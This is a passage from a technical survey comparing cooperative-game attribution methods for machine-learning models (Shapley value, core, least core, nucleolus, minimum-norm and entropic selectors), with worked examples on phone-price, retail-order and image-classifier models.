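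Delbianco and Tohmé present all this as one theorem, but much of it was already known. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) proved the condition on cuts and the equality of the Shapley value and the nucleolus in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*. Their games model cities dividing the income from the highways between them, so they have interactions but no separate worths. Adding separate worths raises each feature's credit by its own worth and leaves every excess unchanged. Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, extended the equality to any game in which, for each feature, the sum of its marginal contributions to a coalition and to the other features outside that coalition is the same for every coalition.

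For a linear model, c(S) is twice the covariance between the combined terms of S and the combined terms of the remaining features. So the core is empty exactly when the features can be split into two groups whose contributions to the prediction are negatively correlated. One negative interaction between two features need not make the core empty if positive interactions outweigh it across every split that separates them.

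By the theorem, choosing the nucleolus as the single attribution for a linear model gives the Shapley value of the same game. In that case, the core adds only the width of the bands and a way to test attributions produced by other methods.

### Phone prices: a wide core

The phone data give the price in rupees and seven characteristics of 807 phones on sale in India. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted the logarithm of the price with LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to zero. The model explains about 66% of the variance of log price in cross-validation. It drops RAM and screen size, so they receive zero credit. None of the remaining interactions is negative, so the game is convex and each feature's band runs from its worth alone to that worth plus all its interactions.

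| Feature | Shapley value and nucleolus | Core band | Mean absolute SHAP | Mean absolute LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | 0.466 | 0.300 to 0.633 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Storage (ROM) | 0.300 | 0.160 to 0.439 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Battery | 0.163 | 0.059 to 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Primary camera | 0.067 | 0.045 to 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Front camera | 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

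The five features' individual worths add up to about 0.565, so interactions account for the other 43.5% of the variance. Most of that belongs to three pairs: ratings and storage (0.186), ratings and battery (0.120), and storage and battery (0.080). Core attributions can divide these amounts in different ways, and the amounts are large enough to change which feature ranks first. One core attribution gives storage all of its interactions and ratings none of theirs, so storage receives 0.439 and ratings receive 0.300. Some rankings are the same in every core attribution. For instance, ratings always rank above the battery because the battery can receive at most 0.267.

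This core is wide, but a small change to the game could empty it. Because the model ignores RAM and screen size, ε* is 0. Without those two features, the smallest cut isolates the front camera and has a weight of about 0.006, so ε* is only about −0.003. Refitting the model to resampled data often empties the core, though ε* is then only slightly above 0.

The bands describe the fitted equation, which is an odd model of the phone market. Both camera coefficients are negative, so a better camera lowers the predicted price. The cameras' interactions with ratings, storage and battery are positive only because camera quality is also negatively correlated with those features in the data.

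### Why the usual SHAP chart falls outside the core

The last two columns of the table come from SHAP and LIME, two standard explanation methods. SHAP computes Shapley values for each phone's predicted price, and LIME fits a simple linear model around each prediction. Overall importance is commonly found by averaging either method's absolute values over the dataset, and Delbianco and Tohmé then rescaled the averages to add up to 1.

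SHAP and LIME both give the primary camera more than any core attribution can. Its SHAP share is 0.126, while the core maximum is 0.089. The front camera's share is also above its core range. Ratings, storage and battery together receive 0.856 from SHAP, although they are worth about 0.905 without the cameras. SHAP under-credits them by 0.050 of the variance, and LIME by 0.073.

Delbianco and Tohmé also express this as a justified objection. Feature i has an objection against feature j if the worth of some coalition containing i but not j is enough to give every member more than its current attribution. The objection is justified if j has no counter-objection, which is a coalition containing j but not i whose worth is enough to match those amounts for any shared members and give its other members at least their current attributions. The attributions without justified objections form the bargaining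 set, which equals the core in a convex game. In the phone model, ratings have a justified objection against the primary camera through the coalition of ratings, storage and battery.

These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they may seem, because the chart and the game measure different quantities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that, for a linear score, a feature's mean absolute Shapley value is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation. The feature's contribution to the variance grows with the square of that product, so mean absolute values spread the credit more evenly. Suppose two independent features have terms with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and distributions of the same shape. They produce 80% and 20% of the variance, and that split is the only core attribution. Their mean absolute SHAP shares are 67% and 33%, so the chart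 is outside the core even though the features don't interact.

The same effect explains the LIME column, whose shares match the absolute coefficients of the standardised features, rescaled to add up to 1, to within 0.001. So the failed core test shows that one cannot read a chart of mean absolute values as a division of variance. It is not evidence against Shapley values, since the Shapley value of the variance game is at the centre of the core. Averaging absolute values is an extra step that "does not have a theoretic foundation", according to *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023).

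### Finding the under-credited coalition

Seven features form only 126 proper coalitions, which a computer can check one by one, but the number roughly doubles with every added feature. If no interaction is negative, a single calculation finds the coalition with the largest excess.

It treats the search as a choice of coalition S, judged by its excess, v(S) − x(S). The excess equals the sum of the interactions whose members are all in S, minus the total credit that the attribution gives the features in S beyond what each is worth alone.

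In the phone model, the coalition of ratings, storage and battery has a value of 0.186 + 0.120 + 0.080 = 0.386. The SHAP shares are 0.125 for ratings, 0.099 for storage and 0.113 for the battery, a total of 0.337. The coalition's excess is the difference, about 0.05. Adding the primary camera would raise the total share by 0.081 but the value by at most 0.044, the sum of all its interactions, so the coalition with the largest excess does not include it.

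To find the best choice for any number of features, build a network that carries flow from a source to a sink. The source connects to each interaction, with a capacity equal to the interaction's size. Each interaction connects to its members with unlimited capacity. Each feature connects to the sink with a capacity equal to its cost. (If a feature receives less than its worth alone, its cost is negative, so it gets a connection from the source instead.)

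A minimum cut is the set of connections with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink. It never includes an unlimited connection, so for each interaction it must remove either the connection carrying the interaction's earnings or the connections carrying the costs of all its members. Its capacity is the sum of the lost earnings and the members' costs, so minimizing it maximizes profit. The features still connected to the source form the coalition with the largest excess. If no coalition makes a profit, the attribution is in the core.

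Deng and Papadimitriou used a similar network for pairwise games, and Delbianco and Tohmé's version also handles interactions among three or more features. The method doesn't work with negative interactions, because a network cannot have negative capacities. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a graph with both positive and negative weights has a negative cut, and therefore whether a pairwise game has an empty core. In practice, this difficulty matters only for models with more than roughly 20 features, which Delbianco and Tohmé give as the limit for checking every coalition.

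### Retail orders: an empty core

The second model predicts the quantity in each of 7,991 US retail orders from 15 features, including store, product, price and several lead times. It is a gradient-boosting model, which adds up the outputs of 300 small decision trees. Delbianco and Tohmé trained it on the first 70% of the orders and computed the worths of all 32,768 coalitions on 500 later orders.

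The forecaster predicts the test orders slightly worse than always guessing their average would (its R² is −0.033). The attributions therefore divide the variance of this fitted model's forecasts among its features, but they contain no information about what drives orders.

The core is empty by a wide margin. The worths of the 15 single features add up to 2.39 times v(N), so no attribution can give each feature at least its own worth. The least-core value ε* is 0.608. The most under-credited coalition consists of the store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel. The nucleolus gives these five features about 0.75, so their worth must be about 1.36. This means the forecasts vary about 36% more when only these five features vary than when all fifteen do.

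Much of this probably comes from unit price, unit cost and margin. These are linearly dependent, and Delbianco and Tohmé point out that the model can get the same information from any two of them. The choice of baseline also matters, because the game lets unit cost vary while holding price and margin at their averages, and most of the resulting combinations break the relation among the three. Part of ε* may therefore reflect how the model responds to orders that could never occur.

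Since the core is empty, the stability bands are ranges over the least core. The Shapley value lies outside them for six features:

| Feature | Nucleolus | Least-core band | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.434 | 0.395 to 0.496 | 0.322 |
| Unit price | 0.169 | 0.135 to 0.183 | 0.093 |
| Product | 0.077 | 0.075 to 0.079 | 0.073 |
| Delivery lead time | −0.008 | −0.018 to 0.003 | 0.027 |
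| Shipping lead time | −0.020 | −0.050 to 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Margin | −0.197 | −0.296 to −0.104 | −0.011 |

The largest gap between the nucleolus and the Shapley value is 0.185, for margin. The Shapley value gives margin almost nothing, while every least-core attribution gives it clearly negative credit, treating it as a feature whose variation offsets that of cost and price. Under the Shapley value, the worst-off coalition is short by 0.790, and 872 coalitions have an excess above ε*. Rescaled mean absolute SHAP values do worse, leaving the same coalition short by more than the variance of the forecasts and 3,072 coalitions with an excess above ε*.

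Most of these bands are narrower than those of the three main phone features, but the credits are no better determined. Allowing a maximum excess slightly above ε* would widen every band that other constraints don't fix. Even the attributions in the narrowest band, for the product, leave some coalition 61% short. The bands for seven of the features include zero, so the least core doesn't determine whether their credit is positive or negative.

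Delbianco and Tohmé also tested how well each attribution predicts which features the model relies on. They set features to the baseline one at a time, from the largest absolute credit to the smallest, and averaged the change in the prediction over the steps. The average change was 0.412 for the nucleolus, 0.390 for SHAP, 0.380 for the Shapley value of the variance game and 0.325 for a random order. The nucleolus's advantage is small and comes from one model with no predictive skill. In the phone model, the nucleolus, SHAP and LIME rank the features identically, so the test cannot distinguish them.

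### Why pairwise surrogates miss the nucleolus

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, a common approach is to evaluate a sample and fit a simpler game to it. The simpler game, or surrogate, usually includes each feature's own effect and the interactions of small groups, and its attribution then stands in for that of the real game. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted surrogates to 2,000 coalitions of the retail game and compared the results with the exact answer:

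| Largest interactions allowed | Terms in the surrogate | R² on other coalitions | Largest error in the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 23 | 0.865 | 0.169 |
| Pairs | 119 | 0.898 | 0.184 |
| Triples | 68 | 0.973 | 0.128 |
| Triples | 239 | 0.996 | 0.038 |
| Triples | 498 | 0.997 | 0.018 |

Adding pairwise terms improves the surrogate's fit but not its estimate of the nucleolus. By the theorem on pairwise games, the nucleolus of a pairwise surrogate is always its Shapley value. The nucleolus of a good pairwise surrogate therefore approaches the real game's Shapley value, which in this case is 0.185 away from the real nucleolus. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) proved in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* that a pairwise surrogate fitted to all coalitions, with suitable weights for coalitions of each size, has exactly the same Shapley value as the real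 game, however poor the fit. The surrogate's nucleolus would then differ from the real one by exactly the gap between the real game's Shapley value and its nucleolus.

A pairwise surrogate leaves out the last term, −20x₁x₂x₃, of the three-feature example from the first section. Without that term, the example is a pairwise game with v(N) = 120, and both the Shapley value and the nucleolus are (50, 40, 30). Restoring the term lowers v(N) by 20 and leaves the other worths unchanged. The Shapley value becomes (43.3, 33.3, 23.3), with the decrease split equally among the features. The nucleolus becomes (50, 30, 20), so the attributions to features 2 and 3 each fall by 10 and the attribution to feature 1 stays the same.

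The Shapley value and the nucleolus always agree when features interact only in pairs. They can differ when three or more features interact, but they do not have to. For example, the symmetric games in the previous section contain a three-feature interaction, yet both attributions give each feature a third.

Shapley estimates can also be corrected for a poor surrogate in a way that nucleolus estimates can't. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a surrogate, then add its Shapley value to an estimate of the Shapley value of the residual game (the real worths minus the surrogate's). This works because the Shapley value, unlike the nucleolus, is linear. In the three-feature example, the nucleolus of the pairwise part is (50, 40, 30) and that of the last term is −6.7 for each feature. Adding them gives the Shapley value of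 the full game instead of its nucleolus, (50, 30, 20).

### A certificate for the wrong game

The minimum-cut test requires non-negative interactions, so one option is to fit a surrogate that allows only those. Such a surrogate is convex, so its core is never empty, and one calculation can certify any attribution in it. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted surrogates of this kind to the retail game with four combinations of settings. Every fit dropped all the interactions and kept only the 15 separate effects, probably because the game's pairwise interactions are negative overall. The R² on other coalitions fell to 0.32.

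An additive game has exactly one core attribution, so the test certified it, with a maximum excess of zero up to rounding. In the real game, the same attribution gives a coalition about 0.715 less than its value. The real game's core is empty, so no attribution could have been correctly certified. The falsely certified attribution still has a smaller maximum excess than the real game's Shapley value, whose maximum excess is 0.790.

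The certificate is false for the model because it compares each coalition's credit with the surrogate's estimate of its worth. If the surrogate understates a coalition's worth, the attribution can under-credit that coalition by the same amount and still pass. This can happen even when R² is high, because R² measures average error over coalitions, while an attribution in the core must credit every coalition with at least its worth. To apply the certificate to the model, we would need a limit on how far the surrogate understates any coalition's worth, and we can't get that limit from a sample of coalitions without further assumptions about the game.

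## How is one attribution chosen from the set, and does the choice matter?

When the least core contains more than one attribution, a program that reports only one needs a rule, called a selector, for picking it. The choice of selector can change which feature ranks first and whether a harmful feature gets positive or negative credit. In the few tests on real data, though, different selectors have mostly given similar results.

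### One game, several attributions

Kera and colleagues compare selectors on the six-feature game described earlier. The four useful features contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14 individually, and together they add a bonus of 60 unless a harmful feature is present. The two identical harmful features contribute 5 each. Kera and colleagues call these contextual distractors because they help a little in most coalitions and do damage only in the most valuable one.

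| Feature | Shapley value | Solver's corner | Minimum-norm | Nucleolus | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, contributes 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, contributes 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, contributes 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, contributes 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Harmful 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Harmful 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
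| Largest excess | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The four least-core methods all reach the minimum of 30, so they can't be ranked by largest excess. They differ in how they divide the two fixed totals, 70 for the useful features and −20 for the harmful ones. Every least-core attribution must give each useful feature at least its own contribution. If a useful feature contributes m and receives x, the coalition of that feature and the two harmful ones is worth m + 10 and receives x − 20. Its excess is 30 + m − x, which is at most 30 only if x is at least m. The useful features' four contributions add up to 40, which leaves 30 of their 70 to divide among them.

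### The corner that a solver returns

A linear program can find a least-core attribution. Its variables are the n credits and the bound ε on the excesses, and it has one constraint for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 proper coalitions. Solvers commonly return a corner of the solution set, and which one depends on the algorithm and its settings.

In the six-feature game, the solver gave three of the useful features exactly what they contribute, and gave the fourth its contribution of 14 plus all of the remaining 30. It gave the two harmful features 5 and −25, although they are identical. Swapping those two credits produces another corner with the same largest excess. A reader who saw only one of these corners would conclude that one of the harmful features helps.

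An iterative algorithm can also leave the choice to chance. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* avoids large linear programs. Its algorithm starts from the equal split, samples batches of coalitions, moves credit towards the under-credited ones, and averages the attributions it produces along the way. The paper gives no rule for choosing among points in the least core, so when there are many, the result depends on the starting point, step sizes, batches and stopping time.

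The algorithm also keeps every credit and ε at or above 0. In the six-feature game, the useful features could then receive at most 50 of the 100 they are worth together, so the smallest achievable maximum excess would rise from 30 to 50. In the three-feature example from the first section, the algorithm would stay at the equal split of 33.3 each, because that split gives every coalition at least what it is worth.

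The paper compares least-core and Shapley importances for models of house prices, diabetes and breast cancer. The two correlate but order the features differently, and the correlation is weakest on the breast cancer data, where no feature dominates. Some of that disagreement could come from the optimiser rather than from the difference between the core and the Shapley value.

### The minimum-norm least core

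The most common selection rule, from Yan and Procaccia, picks the least-core attribution with the smallest sum of squared credits. Only one attribution can qualify, because if two tied, their average would also be in the least core and would have a smaller sum of squares. The shapiq library uses this rule for its core explanation. Its prize example doesn't illustrate the rule's effect, because the least core contains only one division, ($233, $183, $83), which any rule would select.

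One way to compute the attribution is to solve the linear program for ε* and then minimise the sum of squares over its solutions. Li and colleagues proved that minimising ε plus a small multiple of the sum of squares approximates it in a single optimisation, with the solution tending to the minimum-norm least core as the multiple goes to zero. The selection step adds little time when all coalitions are available. In a 20-feature game tested by Kera and colleagues, the linear program took 12.6 seconds alone and 13.3 seconds with the selection step, not counting the time to evaluate the coalitions.

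The rule favours equal credits. In the six-feature game, it uses the spare 30 to raise the credit of all four useful features to 17.5, so their ranking is lost. It would return the same attribution if each of them contributed 10. In the three-feature example, the least core runs from (40, 40, 20) to (60, 20, 20), and the rule picks (40, 40, 20). Features 1 and 2 get equal credit, even though feature 1 adds 40 to feature 3 and feature 2 adds only 20.

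The levelling is stronger in papers that require ε* to be at least 0. The least core then equals the core whenever the core is non-empty, and the minimum-norm attribution is the equal split whenever the equal split is in the core. The three features in the example would get 33.3 each, as would those of any other three-feature model with an output of 100 whose core contains the equal split.

Li and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm least core satisfies all the axioms they list except linearity. It satisfies efficiency and four others. Under equal treatment, two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same credit. Under monotonicity, a feature that never lowers a coalition's worth gets no negative credit, and one that never raises it gets no positive credit. Under consistency, if a new feature adds the same amount c to every coalition, it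 gets c and the other credits stay the same. Under translation invariance, adding a constant to every coalition's worth, including that of the empty coalition, changes no credit.

Their proof requires ε* to be at least 0, and consistency can fail otherwise. If the three-feature model gains a fourth input that it ignores, ε* rises from −20 to 0, as shown earlier, and the first three credits can vary over the whole core. If ε* may be negative, the minimum-norm attribution therefore changes from (40, 40, 20) to (33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0), so the ignored input changes the credit of every other feature. Requiring ε* to be at least 0 removes the inconsistency, but only because the rule then returns the equal split in both cases.

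### The nucleolus, by successive linear programs

The standard way to compute the nucleolus is to solve a sequence of linear programs:

1. Minimise the largest excess over all proper coalitions.
2. Find the coalitions whose excess equals that minimum in every optimal attribution, and fix their excesses there.
3. Minimise the largest excess among the remaining coalitions, fix coalitions in the same way, and repeat until only one attribution is left.

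In the three-feature example, the first program gives ε* = −20 and fixes the excesses of {3} and {1, 2}, so feature 3 receives 20 and features 1 and 2 share 80. If feature 1 receives a, the largest remaining excess is the larger of 20 − a, from {1, 3}, and a − 80, from {2} and {2, 3}. The second program minimizes this at a = 50, so the nucleolus is (50, 30, 20).

The nucleolus handles separate contributions differently from the minimum-norm rule. If a feature's contribution to every coalition rises by 10, raising its credit by 10 leaves every excess unchanged, so its credit under the nucleolus rises by exactly 10. Subtracting the contributions 6, 8, 12 and 14 from the six-feature game leaves a game in which the useful features are interchangeable, so they divide the spare 30 equally. Each receives its own contribution plus 7.5, which preserves their order. The nucleolus also gives unused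 inputs no credit. When the fourth input is added to the three-feature model, the nucleolus is (50, 30, 20, 0).

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A solver returns one optimal attribution, and some coalitions may reach the largest excess at that attribution but not at other optimal ones. Delbianco and Tohmé use a four-feature example to show what happens if a program fixes those coalitions too. Features 1 and 2 produce 1 together, features 2 and 3 produce 1 together, and feature 4 does nothing. The first linear program gives ε* = 0, and the solver may return the corner (1, 0, 1, 0), where {2}, {1, 2} and {2, 3} all have an excess of 0. Fixing all three leaves only (1, 0, 1, 0), so the program stops and reports it.

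The core also contains (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), where {2} has an excess of −1 and the two pairs have −0.5. The excesses of all three coalitions could therefore still be lowered, and the correct procedure reaches this second attribution, the nucleolus. The error gives nothing to the only feature in both interactions. In a five-feature example, the same mistake moves a feature from second place to last.

The wrong answer, (1, 0, 1, 0), is in the core, so checking for positive excesses does not catch it, but Kohlberg's criterion does. An attribution is the nucleolus exactly when, for every threshold, either no proper coalition has an excess at or above it or the coalitions that do form a balanced collection. In a balanced collection, the coalitions can be given positive weights so that every feature has the same total weight. At (1, 0, 1, 0), every coalition with an excess of 0 contains feature 2,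 except {4}. Features 1 and 2 can then have equal totals only if every one of these coalitions that contains feature 2 also contains feature 1. The coalition {2} does not, so the collection is not balanced.

Step 2 can be carried out correctly in several ways. Kera and colleagues solve a further linear program for every coalition not yet fixed, to see whether its excess can fall. Delbianco and Tohmé use the dual multipliers, which come with the solution of a linear program and measure how much the optimum would improve if each constraint were relaxed slightly. A coalition with a positive multiplier has the same excess in every optimal attribution, so the procedure can fix it. Each stage then adds at least one independent equation, and the procedure ends after at most n − 1 stages.

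### The entropic least core

Kera and colleagues propose a smooth approximation to the nucleolus. (They abbreviate it to ELC, which Li and colleagues and shapiq use for the minimum-norm, or egalitarian, least core.) Instead of the largest excess, it minimises

η log Σ exp( [v(S) − x(S)] / η )

over efficient attributions x. The sum runs over all M = 2ⁿ − 2 proper coalitions, and η is a positive number called the temperature. The exponential gives large excesses most of the weight, and the lower the temperature, the more the largest one dominates.

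This quantity is never below the largest excess and exceeds it by at most η log M, so the minimiser's largest excess is at most η log M above ε*. The quantity is strictly convex on the efficient attributions, so it has exactly one minimiser at each temperature. Kera and colleagues use an older theorem about exponential penalties to show that the minimiser tends to the nucleolus as η falls to zero. Once the largest excesses cannot fall further, the next largest determine where the minimiser lies.

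The path is easy to calculate for the three-feature example:

| Temperature η | Entropic least core | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | (43.3, 33.3, 23.3) | −16.7 |
| 10 | (46.5, 32.5, 20.9) | −19.1 |
| 2 | (49.3, 30.7, 20.0) | −20.0 |
| Limit at 0 | (50, 30, 20) | −20 |

At very high temperatures the method minimises the sum of squared excesses, which for three features gives the Shapley value. The temperature thus sets how much weight the method gives the worst-treated coalitions relative to the rest. The temperature is in the same units as the worths, so a setting that suits accuracies between 0 and 1 is 100 times too low for the same accuracies in percent.

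To find the minimiser, Kera and colleagues start from the equal split and adjust it step by step. Each step weights every coalition by exp(excess/η), where η is the temperature, then raises the credit of features that belong to heavily weighted coalitions more often than the average feature. They lower the temperature in nine stages from 1 to 0.002, starting each stage from the previous result. This method has a definite target, unlike an iterative method without a selector. In 60 random games, runs from five different starting points agreed to about 10⁻¹².

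The bound η log M limits the excess, not the distance to the nucleolus. Kera and colleagues therefore measured that distance directly. They used random games and games from three datasets in which the worth of a set of features is a classifier's accuracy:

| Game (features) | Entropic, seconds | Nucleolus solver, seconds | Entropic to nucleolus | Entropic to minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (6) | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.0020 | 0.098 |
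| Random (8) | 0.38 | 1.4 | 0.0028 | 0.081 |
| Medical (9) | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0046 |
| Chemical (13) | 1.1 | 45 | 0.0096 | 0.022 |
| House (16) | 5.4 | 2,151 | 0.0090 | 0.013 |

The last two columns are median Euclidean distances between attributions. On the house data, the entropic method was about 400 times faster than the solver. This understates the gap, because the solver's average excludes the 15 runs, out of 30, that hit a 60-minute limit.

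The comparison overstates the entropic method's advantage, because this nucleolus solver is slow. Delbianco and Tohmé computed the exact nucleolus of their 15-feature retail game in about three seconds on a laptop-class machine. The games and computers differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the separate linear program that Kera and colleagues solve for each unfixed coalition. The entropic method has a clearer advantage for larger games, since it runs well on a graphics processor. With 24 features, it took 214 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 330 seconds for the linear program and minimum-norm step on an ordinary processor. All these methods need the worth of every coalition, which takes almost 17 million model evaluations for 24 features.

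### How much the choice changes the results

Kera and colleagues tested the selectors on larger versions of the six-feature game, with 10 or 14 features. The bonus appears once enough useful features are present, and each harmful feature removes a different share of it. In one set of 60 games, there were as many harmful features as useful ones, plus two neutral features. With all coalitions available, the average scores were as follows:

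| Method | Useful features identified | Harmful features identified | Harmful features given negative credit | Useful pairs in the right order | Harmful pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.208 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Solver's corner | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.256 | 0.897 | 0.373 |
| Minimum-norm | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Entropic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

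The identification scores are average precision, which equals 1 when every feature in the group ranks ahead of all others. The order scores count ties as errors, so a rule that tends to equalize credits scores poorly. Outside the main set of games, the minimum-norm rule never put two harmful features in the right order. In the main set, where games had only two or three harmful features, it correctly ordered a third of the harmful pairs and again two-thirds of the useful pairs.

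An unspecified corner loses most of the least core's advantage over the Shapley value at finding harmful features, so some selector is clearly necessary for this task. The minimum-norm rule is enough to find them, and the entropic method also recovers much of their order. The Shapley value orders both groups perfectly but gives most of the harmful features positive credit. (Computing the least core from a sample of coalitions weakens the identification of harmful features under both selectors.)

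Kera and colleagues built these games around a single bonus that harmful features reduce, so we cannot tell from the scores how often the choice matters for a trained model. They found much smaller differences in their tests on real data. When they removed features in order of credit and retrained a classifier, the entropic and minimum-norm rankings led to average accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on all three datasets. One reason may be that the two selectors chose similar attributions. On the house data in the runtime table, the entropic attribution was 0.009 from the nucleolus and only 0.013 from the minimum-norm attribution.

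The selector also made almost no difference in an image test. Kera and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which a red marker appeared on every dog and on 30% of the cats. They computed attributions for 100 correctly classified cat pictures with the marker, using image patches as features. The patches covering the marker received negative total credit in 67% of these pictures under the solver's corner, the minimum-norm rule and the entropic method, and in 31% under the Shapley value. This test measured the total credit of a group of features. In the six-feature game, the harmful features' total credit is also the same throughout the least core. The choice of selector matters more when comparing features within such a group.

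### Is there a reason to prefer one selector?

Uniqueness alone is a weak reason to choose a rule, because many rules select a single attribution. One such rule selects the least-core attribution closest to the Shapley value, and it also treats equal features equally. In the three-feature example, this rule gives (45, 35, 20), the minimum-norm rule gives (40, 40, 20) and the nucleolus gives (50, 30, 20). Feature 1's lead over feature 2 is therefore 10, 0 or 20, depending on which of these three reasonable rules we use.

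The axioms do not determine the choice either, since the nucleolus satisfies all five that Li and colleagues prove for the minimum-norm least core. Three of them hold for every least-core attribution. Efficiency and translation invariance follow immediately, and monotonicity takes a short argument. If a feature that never lowers a coalition's worth had negative credit, adding it to a coalition would raise the excess, so every coalition with the largest excess would contain it. Moving a little credit to it equally from all the other features would then lower the largest excess, which is impossible in the least core. The same argument in reverse covers a feature that never raises a coalition's worth. Only equal treatment and consistency depend on which attribution is selected, and the nucleolus satisfies consistency even when ε* is allowed to be negative.

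One justification does concern explanation. Li and colleagues read an attribution as an additive approximation of the game. But that reading fits every attribution in the least core, so it supports the set without giving a reason to choose the minimum-norm point. They also proved that if a game is additive, adding features from most to least credit maximizes the total worth of the successive feature sets. When they used this total to compare methods' feature rankings on 12 datasets, the minimum-norm rule came first on two, and no method came first on all 12. They did not test the nucleolus.

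The minimum-norm rule is still cautious in one sense. It gives one feature more credit than another only if moving even a little credit from the first to the second would push the largest excess above ε*. But it can hide differences that are plainly in the model, such as the one between contributions of 6 and 14.

The nucleolus seems better suited to explaining a model. It applies the least core's standard to the remaining coalitions and gives each feature full credit for its separate contribution. Preferring equal shares makes sense when people divide money, but not for features, which have no claim to equality.

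The nucleolus still depends on conventions, such as comparing coalitions' excesses without adjusting for coalition size. If we divided each excess by the number of features in the coalition first, the three-feature example would still have a single best attribution, but it would be (53.3, 33.3, 13.3). We can't determine from the model which comparison is right.

Delbianco and Tohmé depend less on any such convention because they report each feature's stability band along with its nucleolus credit. In the six-feature game, the most useful feature has a nucleolus credit of 21.5 and a band from 14 to 44. Each harmful feature has a credit of −10 and a band from −25 to 5. A reader who saw only the nucleolus credits would not know how much the credits can vary within the least core.

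## What holds for every attribution in the least core?

Some quantities are the same in every least-core attribution, even when there are infinitely many. In the six-feature game, either harmful feature can get positive credit in some least-core attribution, but their credits always sum to −20.

If ε* is allowed to be negative, every least core fixes the total attribution of at least one coalition of features. This is because at least one coalition has a positive dual multiplier in the linear program for ε*, which fixes its excess and therefore its total. Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*, call a coalition with a fixed total essential. The totals of other coalitions can vary within limits.

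### A limit on the credit of any group

Take any group of features D, and write C for all the other features. In the least core, the excess of C is at most ε*, so C receives at least v(C) − ε*. D receives whatever is left of v(N), so

x(D) ≤ v(N) − v(C) + ε*.

Every least-core attribution therefore gives D at most what the model loses without it, plus ε*. This bound holds for any selector, and Nagarajan and colleagues base their comparison with the Shapley value on it. The constraint on D itself means that D also receives at least v(D) − ε*.

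For the two harmful features in the six-feature game, the upper limit is 50 − 100 + 30 = −20 and the lower limit is 10 − 30 = −20, so their credits always total −20 in the least core. For one harmful feature alone, the lower limit is −25 and the upper limit is 50 − 45 + 30 = 35, although its credit never exceeds 5 in the least core. The upper limit is loose because it comes from the constraint on C alone.

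The bound weakens as ε* grows because the least core allows C to receive up to ε* less than it is worth, and whatever C loses goes to D. In the retail model, ε* is 61% of the total, so the bound forces a feature's credit below zero only if holding that feature at its baseline would raise the variance of the forecasts by more than 61%.

### Contextual distractors

Nagarajan and colleagues apply the bound to image classifiers. They call a group of features D a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image, C, lowers the score of the class being explained by at least some γ > 0, that is, if v(N) − v(C) ≤ −γ. D may still raise the score when little else is visible. For example, flames might raise the stove score when most of the picture is hidden but lower it when the stove is visible.

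An earlier definition, which Kera and colleagues still use, requires only that D lower the score by γ when added to some set of the other features. The stricter definition suits the bound better, because harm measured with some of the other features missing does not by itself limit x(D). Under the stricter definition, x(D) ≤ ε* − γ, so every least-core attribution gives D negative credit when γ > ε*.

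To compare this with the Shapley value, treat D as a single player and let m be the number of other features. Write rₖ for the average change in the score when D joins k of them. The Shapley value of D is the plain average of r₀, r₁, …, rₘ, and rₘ is v(N) − v(C). The Shapley value therefore exceeds every least-core credit for D whenever

(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ)/(m + 1) > rₘ + ε*.

Nagarajan and colleagues also assume that rₖ never rises as k grows. This gives a condition that is easier to interpret. If D still adds more than β on average to contexts of k features, the Shapley value exceeds every least-core credit by at least

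(β + γ)(k + 1)/(m + 1) − ε*.

The gap is thus more certain when D helps in most context sizes and does a lot of harm when added last, and when ε* is small.

In the six-feature game, adding the harmful pair raises the value of every set of useful features by 10, except the complete set, whose value it lowers by 50. Treated as a single player, the pair has a Shapley value of (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2, which is 18 above its least-core credit of −20. The two features' separate Shapley values sum to +6, so merging the features changes the sign.

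The theorem guarantees a gap only if the distractor stays helpful for most context sizes and turns harmful late, a limitation that Nagarajan and colleagues do not discuss. The excesses of D and C always add up to v(D) + v(C) − v(N), which equals r₀ − rₘ, so ε* is at least half of that. The theorem's condition can therefore hold only if the average of all the rₖ is above the midpoint of r₀ and rₘ. If D's contribution falls linearly as the context grows, the average equals the midpoint and the theorem guarantees no gap.

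Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their images as near-linear. They plot it against the context's class score, not the context's size, so the theorem may still apply. But if the decline is also near-linear in size, something other than this bound must explain the gaps they found.

### The red-marker test

Nagarajan and colleagues used the image test set-up from the previous section, with a red marker on every dog and some of the cats. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and divided each of 100 cat pictures that had the marker into 64 patches.

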